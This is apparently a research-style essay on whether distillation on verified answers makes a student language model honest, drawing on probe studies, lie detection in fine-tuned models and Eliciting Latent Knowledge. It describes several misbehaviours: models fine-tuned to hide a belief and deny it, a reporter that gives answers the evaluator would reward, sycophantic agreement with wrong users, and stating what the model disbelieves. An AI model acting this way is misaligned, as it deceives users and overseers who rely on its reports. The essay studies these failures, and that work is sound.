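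On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Average accuracy was 21.2% for the model's default answer and 23.7% when the probe chose among the samples. It reached 32.0% when the researchers also added the correct answer wherever the samples lacked it.

These results are good evidence that activations contain information about the right answer that doesn't reach the output. It is less clear whether the model believes the answer, because *K* measures only the ranking. In the Volvo example, *K* is a perfect 8/8, but the probe gives "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. If 0.5 is the threshold for representing an answer as true, the model represents neither as true. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't test whether the models knew related facts, which they list as a limitation.

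A more basic doubt is whether a probe detects truth at all. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe using a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. It was 81% to 83% accurate on plain statements of scientific fact, depending on the layer. When they negated some of the statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. New probes trained on both the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies were still only 53% to 60% accurate on the negated scientific statements. The probes had apparently learned some other feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences.

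Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more varied training data would improve probes but wouldn't remove the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and those statements have other properties in common. A follow-up paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), gives examples such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected any of these properties would score well on the test set but fail on the obscure or disputed claims that someone might want to use it on. Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss a method by Burns and colleagues that looks for internal features that behave consistently across statements and their negations. This method has the same problem, because many properties other than belief are consistent in this way.

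Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects.
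- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing output.

A high score on a test set shows only the first.

Later work has weakened the objection about negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes from different layers. Probes trained on the simplest factual statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all negated statements. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. The choice of layer matters a great deal, but it may not explain the earlier failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of the network. A probe that handles negation could also still be detecting one of the other properties that accompany truth.

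For a student model, it matters more whether probes still work on statements learned through fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They compared four methods: two probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When they instead instructed the original models to lie, the probes and the probability classifier had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest statements, so guessing scores 0.5. On the fine-tuned models, the two methods from earlier work fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe the researchers designed reached 0.65.

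The language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen fine-tuned models whose reasoning stated the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this makes the test somewhat circular. Testing a lie detector requires models whose beliefs are already known, and establishing those beliefs requires another kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

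### Use of the fact in further inferences

If a model believes something, it should rely on that belief even when nobody is asking about it. One of Cooney and colleagues' fine-tuned models treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They asked it to translate into French a short text that begins "Yesterday I went to the bakery". French marks gender in the past participle and in adjectives, and the model used the feminine forms "je suis allée" and "contente". When they asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it answered that it had no information. A neutral question alone would therefore have missed a belief that the model relied on in its translation.

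In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined tests of this kind with probes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, with 300 question-and-answer examples for each. The fine-tuned models gave in-character answers to 98.4% of questions about their identity. The researchers then tested the models on false claims that people believed in the character's time, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light.

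In one test, Sturgeon and colleagues inserted such a claim as if the model had said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. Both tests come from earlier work on implanting false facts in models. The third measure used a probe, with a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They retrained the probe after each kind of fine-tuning and recorded how far the claims had moved towards 1.

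| Training | Movement of the probe score | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches the model to prefer in-character responses over its own out-of-character ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written in character. Emergent misalignment is a broad worsening of a model's behaviour after training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice. The last row covers a different set of false claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

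Fine-tuning on answers is the closest of the three to ordinary distillation, and it changed what the model said far more than what it represented as true. The model usually gave up its character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. It did not back down from every challenge, since in 64.9% of cases it defended claims that are true and were also accepted in the character's time. In the other two rows, training shifted the internal representation further, but only part of the way from false to true.

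The probe and the behavioural tests also agreed on individual claims, but only weakly. Models fine-tuned on answers in character defended about 7% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The old beliefs scored 0.43 after this fine-tuning, which implies a score of roughly 0.38 before it. The probe therefore already rated these plausible falsehoods well above the average false statement, perhaps because it partly measures plausibility. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

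The experiment also differs from distillation in two important ways. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the role-play instructions in the prompt during testing, so the model had an obvious reason to say things it didn't represent as true. A student model has no such instructions, and the answers it learns are true.

Tests of whether a model uses a fact can miss a belief, because a model may believe the fact and still be unable to work out what follows from it. A student that knows the conductor has died may list her for next season because it didn't connect her death with the task. A student that thinks she is alive could make the same mistake. A researcher can partly correct for this by giving the student similar tasks about people whose deaths it knew of before fine-tuning. If it uses those facts 70% of the time and the new ones 30%, difficulty with inference alone probably doesn't explain the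 gap.

### What training on plain questions does to each measure

MASK can infer a model's belief from neutral questions because they lack the pressure that might make the model answer falsely. In distillation, however, the developer trains the student on the neutral question itself. If a researcher asks the fine-tuned student three times whether the conductor is alive, it will answer each time that she died in March. By MASK's measure, the student believes this. It may well believe it, but it would give the same answers if it had learned only the wording.

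Training of this kind can also hide the belief-statement gap. If the researcher measures both B and S with the same plain questions, the two are the same answer. As long as the student answers consistently, its measured belief accuracy equals its accuracy and the measured gap is zero, whatever it actually believes. When training raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, measured belief accuracy also rises to 90%, and the student appears perfectly honest.

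MASK's indirect questions offer some protection, because the training set may not contain them. If one of the student's answers is that the conductor died in March and another describes her plans for the autumn, the answers are inconsistent and MASK records no belief. But MASK includes only two such questions, and only for yes-or-no propositions.

A pressure prompt can even lead MASK to classify an honest answer as a lie. Suppose a talent agency's instructions tell the student to promote the conductor, and a concert hall asks whether she is available in November. If the student says yes, MASK would compare this with the trained answer that she has died and classify it as a lie. But if the student still treats her as alive in every other context, its belief matches the reply to the concert hall rather than the trained answer.

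Fine-tuning also directly affects measures based on output probabilities, because it raises the probability of the verified answer. On trained questions, a *K* computed from these probabilities should approach 1 even if nothing else in the student has changed. P(True) is less directly affected, because the training pairs don't include judgments of whether an answer is correct. But training may still raise P(True) for the verified answer, since the student would now give that answer itself, and models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

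Probes avoid part of the problem because the loss depends only on the output, so the activations that a probe reads don't have to change in the same way. In the role-play study they hardly did. But fine-tuning can rotate the direction in which a model represents truth, which makes a probe trained before fine-tuning unreliable. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this rotation with the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.82 after fine-tuning on in-character answers and 0.40 after Open Character Training. A researcher should therefore train a new probe on the student and keep the verified answers out of the probe's training data, so that it can't simply learn to recognise them.

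Even then, a higher score is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning makes the verified answer more likely as text, and if a probe partly tracks likelihood, its score will rise for that reason alone. A score that stays low is more informative, provided the probe still works on other facts in the fine-tuned student. This is worth checking because Cooney and colleagues found that their two earlier methods did little better than guessing after fine-tuning.

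Testing whether the model uses a fact in further inferences avoids this problem best, because the training pairs need not include any task that depends on the fact. How well it does so depends on how different the test is from the training questions. The fine-tuned student in the study of natural disasters answered 80% of indirect questions correctly, but some of those were close to the questions it had trained on. Planning a concert season is a more distant test than asking which countries needed aid after an earthquake, though it too would lose its value if the developer added concert planning to the training set.

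A student may also represent different things as true in different settings. If it says that the conductor died but lists her for next season, the listing shows what it treats as true while planning, but doesn't establish what it represented while answering the direct question. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows that it is lying in the context where it makes the statement. They note that some earlier work requires only that the model holds the contrary belief in some context. The student disbelieves its own answer by the looser standard, but by the stricter one it may have no belief about the conductor when it answers.

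Training causes the contamination, so a researcher can avoid some of it by measuring the student's beliefs before training. Neutral questions work as well then as they do for any other model, and the researcher can use them with the other measures to sort the training questions by what the student already believes.

| Prior state | Answers to neutral questions | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Known and said | The verified answer each time | The student also uses it in other tasks |
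| Known but unsaid | A different answer, or none | A probe or P(True) favours the verified answer |
| Unknown | Answers that vary between attempts | No answer is a clear favourite |
| Disbelieved | The same contradictory answer each time | The student uses that answer in other tasks |

The sorting still depends on which measure the researcher trusts. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 on the Volvo question, so its answers to neutral questions would often suggest that it disbelieves the correct answer. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, which suggests that Gemma knows the answer but doesn't say it. Training Gemma to say "Volvo Buses" would bring its statements closer to what it represents as true if the probe is right, but would at first make it say something it disbelieves if the neutral answers are right.

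## What imitating verified answers rewards

Fine-tuning makes no use of this sorting. The loss on a verified answer is the same whether or not the student believes the answer, as long as the student gives it the same probability. This leads to an argument against expecting honesty from imitation:

1. The loss depends on the student only through its output probabilities on the training questions.
2. Two students can have the same output probabilities on those questions and hold different beliefs.
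3. Two such students have the same loss.
4. So minimising the loss does not, by itself, favour a student that believes its answers over one that doesn't.

Suppose two students both give "No, she died in March" a probability of 99% when a user asks whether the conductor is alive. The first has updated everything it represents about her. The second has learned the new answer only for the direct question and still treats her as alive in every other task. The loss is about 0.01 for both, so it favours neither student. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the data fit more than one explanation.

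### Whether the loss depends only on outputs

With hard targets, the first premise follows from the loss formula. Soft targets and on-policy distillation compare more of the student's probabilities, but those probabilities are still outputs.

Developers often add a penalty on large weights, and this penalty does depend on the student's internal workings. It isn't directly connected to what the student believes, but it may favour a simpler student, which matters if honesty is the simpler solution.

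A loss based on logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, can also constrain the student more tightly. According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), such a loss limits how far the student's representations can differ from the teacher's. But a human reviewer can't supply logits. And if the teacher has an obituary in its input and the student doesn't, copying the teacher's representation of the question might give the student the fact, or only the teacher's representation of having just read it.

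### Whether equal outputs allow different beliefs

The second premise is plausible if belief involves more than answering the training questions. Evans and colleagues expect a good method of attributing beliefs to an AI system to predict how the system behaves wherever it acts competently, and to correspond naturally to the computations that cause the behaviour. The two students in the example differ in both respects.

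There are also mathematical results on how much a network's outputs reveal about its internal representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that compute the probability of a token *y* after a text *x* as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(h(x) \cdot w(y)\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left(h(x) \cdot w(v)\right)}$$

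Here *h*(*x*) is the list of numbers the network computes from the text *x* just before its output, and *w*(*y*) is a list of the same length for the token *y*. This family includes language models such as GPT-2.

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every token after every possible text, and their lists are varied enough, then *h*(*x*) = *A h′*(*x*), where *h′* belongs to the second model and *A* is a fixed invertible matrix. If a linear probe on the first model scores statements by *c* · *h*(*x*), then a probe on the second model that uses *A*<sup>T</sup>*c* gives every statement the same score, because *c* · *h*(*x*) = (*A*<sup>T</sup>*c*) · *h′*(*x*). *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result that requires less variety in the lists. Under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same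 output probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that the difference between the representations of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest".

The premise would therefore be doubtful if it covered every possible input. Two students that gave the same output on every input would also propose the same guest conductors and respond the same way to every challenge. A linear probe on their final representations could not distinguish them, though their earlier layers might still differ.

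But the loss covers only the training questions, and the match there is only approximate. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a close match between two models' outputs doesn't guarantee similar representations. They build a second model from a first by shuffling the positions of the tokens, then moving each text's representation so that it still lies nearest to the same token. The two models agree on the most likely token but differ on which tokens are close to it. As the numbers representing the tokens in both models are scaled up, probability concentrates on the most likely token and the difference between the models' outputs shrinks towards zero. The representations of the texts don't change, and no linear map turns one model's set into the other's.

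They extend the result to data with one correct label for each input, as in distillation with a single verified answer per question. Two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss on such data and still have very different representations. In their experiments with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, some trained models with similar accuracy had substantially different representations.

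These results show that imitation allows internal differences between models, but not that those differences concern truth. Two models could arrange their representations differently while treating the same statements as true. In synthetic tests, wider networks also tended to learn more similar representations, which suggests that large models might differ less than the theorem allows. But the second premise requires only that differences concerning truth be possible, and the pair of students in the conductor example makes that plausible.

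A broader training set also leaves less room for different beliefs. If the developer adds questions about the conductor's future concerts, her successor and the settlement of her estate, a student that has learned only one answer no longer fits the training set. A student could still learn each answer separately without representing her death, but it would have to learn more of them as questions are added.

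### Whether belief is the simpler way to fit the answers

The conclusion is only about the loss, which is one part of training. By the same reasoning, no finite set of examples could favour a network that adds over one that has memorised the sums in its training set. But networks often learn general rules, because the training procedure makes some solutions more likely than others.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that these tendencies favour simplicity. Networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and more of the possible weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones. The paper also discusses experiments by Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes without seeing the right answers. They did so more reliably after further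 training on unlabelled material from the task, perhaps because this made the relevant concepts more prominent in the model.

In distillation, this suggests that it may be simpler for a student to report what it already represents as true than to store a second set of answers beside its beliefs. This is a serious objection to reading the underdetermination argument as a prediction of dishonesty. It is most convincing when the student already has the right belief and the training pairs give it many consistent examples of stating that belief.

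When the student disbelieves a verified answer, the rule "report what you believe" fits the data only if the belief changes. A student that revises its belief ends up with one record of the conductor, while one that keeps the old belief and learns the verified reply ends up with two, so the honest student's finished network is simpler. But fine-tuning starts from a network in which the old belief already supports many other answers, and it makes small changes that raise the probability of one reply. Attaching that reply to the direct question may take a smaller change than revising everything connected with the old belief. Simplicity could therefore favour either student, depending on whether one measures the finished network or its distance from the starting point.

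Harris and colleagues also distinguish scattered errors in the training feedback from systematic ones. A network may not learn scattered errors, because it would have to memorise each one, but errors that follow a simple pattern are easy to learn. One example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its user because human raters tend to reward agreement.

A pattern in correct answers can have the same effect. Suppose a student believes many popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, and the verified answers reject them. The student could revise each belief or learn to answer no to any claim that sounds like a myth. That rule is simple and fits all these answers, but it doesn't require the student to change what it believes about goldfish. It would also lead the student to deny that bananas are slightly radioactive, which is true but sounds like a myth.

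### Reporting a belief or predicting the labeller

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyse the same kind of ambiguity using an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would let a robber take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering, so in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone.

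The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases that people can label with confidence, and hope that it will answer honestly in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit the labels:

- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and expresses it in human terms.
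- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters give the same answers in training and so have the same loss. But when a theft leaves no visible trace, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

In distillation, the check takes the place of the human labeller. A student like the translator states what it represents as true, while a student like the simulator states the answer it expects the check to have accepted. Both can produce the sentence "She died in March", but the second student needs only to represent that the check would accept it. If that student also represented the check as reliable and connected this with the expected acceptance, it would have reason to believe the sentence. Without that connection, it may state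 the sentence without representing it as true.

The two settings differ mainly in which side has more information. In the vault, the model has information that the labeller can't see, so predicting the labeller's judgment leads to false answers. In distillation, the check has information that the student lacks, so a student that predicts the check's result may be more accurate than one that reports its own beliefs.

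Verified labels therefore help less than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues think access to the truth would help in their vault example, because a reporter that copied human mistakes would then have a higher loss. They also note that the direct translator incurs loss whenever the labeller knows something the model doesn't. This is a minor issue in the vault example, but a main purpose of distillation is to supply knowledge the student lacks.

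A reporter that simulates human answers can reproduce every systematic mistake in the labels, so it gets a lower loss than one that honestly translates the model's beliefs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* estimates that if training the honest reporter takes 10,000 examples, the labelling error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000. For a student that reports unchanged beliefs, every answer it disbelieves acts as a labelling error, even though the label is right. If the student disbelieves 20 answers in 100, the rate is 2,000 in 10,000.

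This comparison assumes that beliefs stay fixed. The vault's predictor still has to forecast the video, which helps keep its representation of the diamond stable. A student has no separate task like this during fine-tuning, and training changes the same weights that store its beliefs. The student can therefore fit an answer it disbelieves by coming to believe it, and the loss does not discourage this.

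Christiano and colleagues also consider whether favoring simplicity would select the translator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, which should make it more complicated. As a counterexample, they imagine a predictor that represents the world as low-level physics. Counting the people in a room from the positions of atoms could take a longer program than imitating a human observer. The counterexample is weaker for a language model answering whether a conductor is alive, since the model learned from human text and probably represents people and deaths in roughly human terms. But predicting the check may also be simple, because the model has read many obituaries and reference works.

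Another proposal penalises the time a reporter takes to answer, since the translator can reuse the predictor's work. This wouldn't help much with a student that answers in one pass, because it does about the same amount of computation per token whichever rule it follows.

### Four kinds of training answer

The underdetermination argument is about what imitation doesn't guarantee. How imitation actually affects honesty depends on what the student model believed and said before training, so the four prior states need to be considered separately.

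**Known and said.** There is little to change. If the student gives the verified answer a probability of 95%, the loss is about 0.05.

If the student already represents the verified answer as true but doesn't give it, training it to give that answer makes it both more accurate and more honest.

**Unknown.** Training replaces a guess with a true statement, but that statement is honest only if the student also comes to believe it.

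When the student disbelieves the verified answer, training replaces its sincere wrong answer with a true one, and the student stops being honest on that question unless its belief changes too. If the verified answer starts with a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6, roughly 90 times the loss on a well-known answer that starts at about 95%. Training therefore improves the fit most on the questions where the student is most at risk of saying something it doesn't believe.

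This example uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. A developer trains a student on 100 questions. The student knows and gives the answers to 50, and knows but doesn't give the answers to 5. It guesses on 25 questions whose answers it doesn't know and gets 5 of them right. On the remaining 20, it sincerely states a belief that contradicts the verified answer. The last two columns assume that the student fits every verified answer perfectly.

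| Prior state | Questions | Correct before | Matches belief before | Matches belief after, if no belief changes | Matches belief after, if every belief follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and said | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Known but unsaid | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unknown | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Disbelieved | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **55** | **70** | **55** | **100** |

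In both cases, accuracy rises from 55 to 100, and the student ends up giving the same answers to the 100 questions. The number of statements that match the student's beliefs falls from 70 to 55 in one case and rises from 70 to 100 in the other.

Training also changes the kind of mismatch between the student's statements and its beliefs. Before training, 5 statements contradict its beliefs and 25 have no belief behind them. If no belief changes, 20 statements contradict its beliefs after training and 25 still have no belief behind them. Those 25 are now all true, whereas 20 of the 25 were false before.

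The accuracy of 100 also assumes that the check made no mistakes. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse this problem in small mathematical networks where the teacher lacks one factor that affects the true answers. They prove that as the factor gets stronger, the difference between student and teacher doesn't change, while the student's error relative to the truth grows. A developer who monitors only the fit to the teacher would not notice the growing error. If the check were wrong on 4 of the 100 questions, a perfect fit would give an accuracy of 96, and a student whose beliefs followed the answers would be honestly mistaken on those 4.

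### When honesty rises and when it falls

Between the two extremes, some beliefs follow the training and others don't. Let *K*, *U*, *I* and *D* be the numbers of questions that are known and said, known but unsaid, unknown, and disbelieved. Let *g* be the share of unknown answers that become beliefs and *f* the share of disbelieved ones that do. (This *g* is separate from the belief-statement gap, which had the same letter earlier.)

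Before training, the student's statements match its beliefs on the known-and-said questions and on the disbelieved ones, which makes *K* + *D*. After a perfect fit, they match on *K* + *U* + *gI* + *fD*. The change is

$$(K + U + gI + fD) - (K + D) = U + gI - (1 - f)D$$

In the example, *U* is 5, *I* is 25 and *D* is 20. With *f* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.2, the change is 5 + 5 − 10 = 0, so the number of honest statements stays at 70 even though the student becomes 45 points more accurate. The table gives the number of honest statements for other values.

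| | *g* = 0 | *g* = 0.2 | *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0 | 55 | 60 | 80 |
| *f* = 0.5 | 65 | 70 | 90 |
| *f* = 1 | 75 | 80 | 100 |

For this mixture of questions, honesty stays the same when *f* = 0.75 − 1.25*g*. If none of the unknown answers become beliefs, three quarters of the disbelieved ones must. If 60% of the unknown answers become beliefs, none of the disbelieved ones need to.

After a perfect fit, every statement the student makes is true, so a statement is honest exactly when the student's belief is true. Before training, the student was honest on 70 questions, including 20 where it sincerely stated a false belief. It had true beliefs only on the 55 known questions, so it now needs 70 true beliefs to stay as honest as it was.

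By the formula, training on questions whose verified answers the student initially disbelieves cannot raise the number of honest statements, because the student was already honest on all of them. A training set about people who have died since the student's training data ended would consist largely of such questions. If the student learned to give the verified answers to 100 such questions but came to believe only 90 of them, the number of correct answers would rise from 0 to 100 and the number of honest statements would fall from 100 to 90.

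In this example, unknown questions can't lower the share of statements that match the student's beliefs, but only because the student guessed at them before training. Had it replied "I don't know" to all 25, it would have made 75 statements, 70 of which (93%) matched its beliefs. If training then taught it to answer all 100 questions without changing any belief, the share would fall to 55%. The developer would be replacing honest refusals with true statements that don't reflect any belief.

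The formula treats belief as all or nothing and assumes that training leaves the known answers unchanged. It also groups a student that loses its old belief without adopting the new one with a student that keeps the old belief. A researcher may want to report these cases separately, because the first student asserts something it has no view on, while the second asserts something it rejects.

The values of *f* and *g* have to come from experiments, and the studies of role-play and of natural disasters point in different directions.

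### Questions outside the training set

Users will mostly ask questions that aren't in the training set, and the student's answers to those will depend on the rule it has learned. Suppose it gets 100 new questions with the same mixture of prior states, and training hasn't changed its beliefs about any of them. On 10 of the 20 disbelieved questions, it correctly represents what a reference work would say but treats a different answer as true.

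| Rule learned | Questions answered | True statements | Statements that match belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the trained answers and otherwise answer as before | 100 | 55 | 70 |
| State beliefs, and decline when there is none | 75 | 55 | 75 |
| State what the check would find, and guess if unsure | 100 | 70 | 65 |

All three rules can fit the original training set perfectly, though the second does so only if the student has come to believe the answers in it. On the new questions, the student that predicts the check gives the most true answers and makes the most statements that don't match its beliefs. It gives 10 more true answers than either of the other students on the disbelieved questions, where it says what it expects a reference work to contain. It gains another 5 over the first student by stating known answers that the first leaves unsaid, and another 5 over the second through lucky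 guesses. If it knew less about reference works, it would lose those 10 true answers and still be guessing on the unknown questions.

A developer who compared only accuracy would choose this student. The student that states its beliefs makes only 20 false statements, all sincere mistakes, and makes clear which 25 questions it can't answer.

Harris and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a rule about its evaluator and apply it to a new evaluator. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one-digit addition problems, each with a user's proposed answer, and asked it whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which the prompt stated. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, a level not included in training.

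The model accepted wrong answers in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% after training on the same rewards without the descriptions and 47.6% with randomly assigned descriptions. The original model accepted 47.4%. Harris and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It suggests that a model can learn the simulator's rule, which is to give whatever answer a particular evaluator would reward, and that this rule can produce more accurate answers when the evaluator is strict. Ordinary question-and-answer pairs don't describe the check, so a student would have to infer from the answers what passes it.

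The average of 21.6% also combines runs with very different results. Harris and colleagues trained the model nine times with accurate descriptions, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. In six runs the model learned to adjust to the evaluator, and in three it kept its original habit of agreeing with the user. The experiment shows that the same training procedure can produce students that behave very differently under conditions that training left out. It doesn't cleanly show that students with equal loss can learn different rules, because the models in those three runs may have fitted the rewards less well.

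## Answers the student knows but does not say

Verified targets are most likely to make a student more honest on known-but-unsaid questions, where giving the verified answer also means stating what it already represents as true. The invented example had only 5 such questions in 100. For verified targets to improve honesty much, these questions have to be common, and training on some of them has to improve the answers to others. The argument is:

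1. On many questions, a model represents the right answer as true and gives a different one.
2. Verified answers to some of these questions train it to state what it already represents.
3. Learning to do this in general may be simpler than memorising each reply, so the change carries over to questions outside the training set.
4. The model's statements therefore match its beliefs more often, even on questions that nobody has checked.

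How far this holds depends on why the answer differs from what the model represents internally. The model may be imitating a common human error, agreeing with the user, or failing to retrieve something it has stored.

### Imitating common errors

A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, including their mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, define an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given the training text. They wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that some people answer falsely. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

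The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family, as one would expect if the false answers came from learning the training text well.

These results don't show that the models knew the true answers. Lin and colleagues counted "I don't know" as truthful, and only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. Changing the prompt had a large effect on how often the model was truthful but not on how often it was both truthful and informative, so the better prompts seem to have produced safer answers without bringing out more knowledge. A model that has read a superstition often enough may also believe it, in which case the question belongs with those whose true answers the model disbelieves.

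Probes give more direct evidence. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained linear probes to identify the correct option in five models, on benchmarks that included tests of truthfulness, and found that the probes were often right when the model chose wrongly. However, a probe can also succeed by picking up cues in the wording of the options. The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA contained many such cues. *Gaming TruthfulQA* showed that a decision tree, a short series of simple rules, could get 79.6% right without seeing the questions.

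*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, from the benchmark's creators, responds with a version that offers two options of similar length and format. It also reports that larger models no longer do worse, even before assistant training. Models without assistant training still score well below assistants of similar general ability, which the paper takes as evidence that this training makes models substantially more truthful. The argument for verified targets predicts this, but assistant training mixes many kinds of data, and the comparison doesn't measure what models believe.

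According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced, was probably already close to human performance on the two-option version. That version has its own surface cues to the correct answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, a classifier that used only such cues fell to near chance only after 314 of the 790 pairs were removed. TruthfulQA is now more useful for explaining one cause of false answers than for testing current models.

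### Agreeing with the user

Later training can introduce errors too. Developers often train models on human ratings. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) points out that these ratings reward fluent, confident and agreeable answers without directly supervising the model's internal states. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) also notes that raters often prefer a fluent or confident response even when it is wrong.

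In the experiment by Harris and colleagues, the model accepted 47.4% of users' wrong answers to one-digit additions before any training on the task. A model of that size can presumably add 3 and 4, so it probably represented many of these answers as false when it accepted them.

Training on verified answers to plain questions may not stop the student from agreeing with users who are wrong. If the training pair is "What is 3 + 4?" and "7", the student doesn't learn what to say when a user insists that the answer is 8. To reduce this agreement, a developer would probably have to include questions in which the user states a wrong opinion.

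Some apparent cases of hidden knowledge come from a bias toward one answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "yes" to every question in a yes-or-no task and so scored exactly 50%. Its score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no", but the size of the gap still carried information about the right answer. Changing how large the gap must be to count as a "yes" recovers that information without a probe.

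The same problem complicates a medical example in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B had a 98.2% chance of ranking a hazardous case above a benign one, while the model's written replies reported 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes the 53-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures measure different things. A model that ranks cases almost perfectly would still miss many hazards if its threshold for reporting one were too high.

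### Failing to recall a stored fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether factual errors come from missing knowledge or failed recall. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to just before the answer. The model then either continued the text or answered a question that replaced the last sentence. They counted a fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks.

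A fact counted as known only if the model passed a stricter test without the article's text, answering each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the article's direction and two reversed it. For example, the reverse of "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from each of 13 models, with and without thinking (reasoning a model writes before it answers).

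The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with it. Over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors came from failed recall rather than missing knowledge, and this share was even larger in stronger models.

These shares depend partly on the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly, so a model that gets three of the four right counts as failing to recall. The results also vary with model size. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. A small student is therefore likely to lack many more facts than GPT-5.2.

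Encoding is also a behavioural measure, and a model could complete a familiar passage without believing what it says. Two other results suggest that models learn more than the wording. When Calderon and colleagues gave models several options to choose from, the models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, although most did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer themselves. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded.

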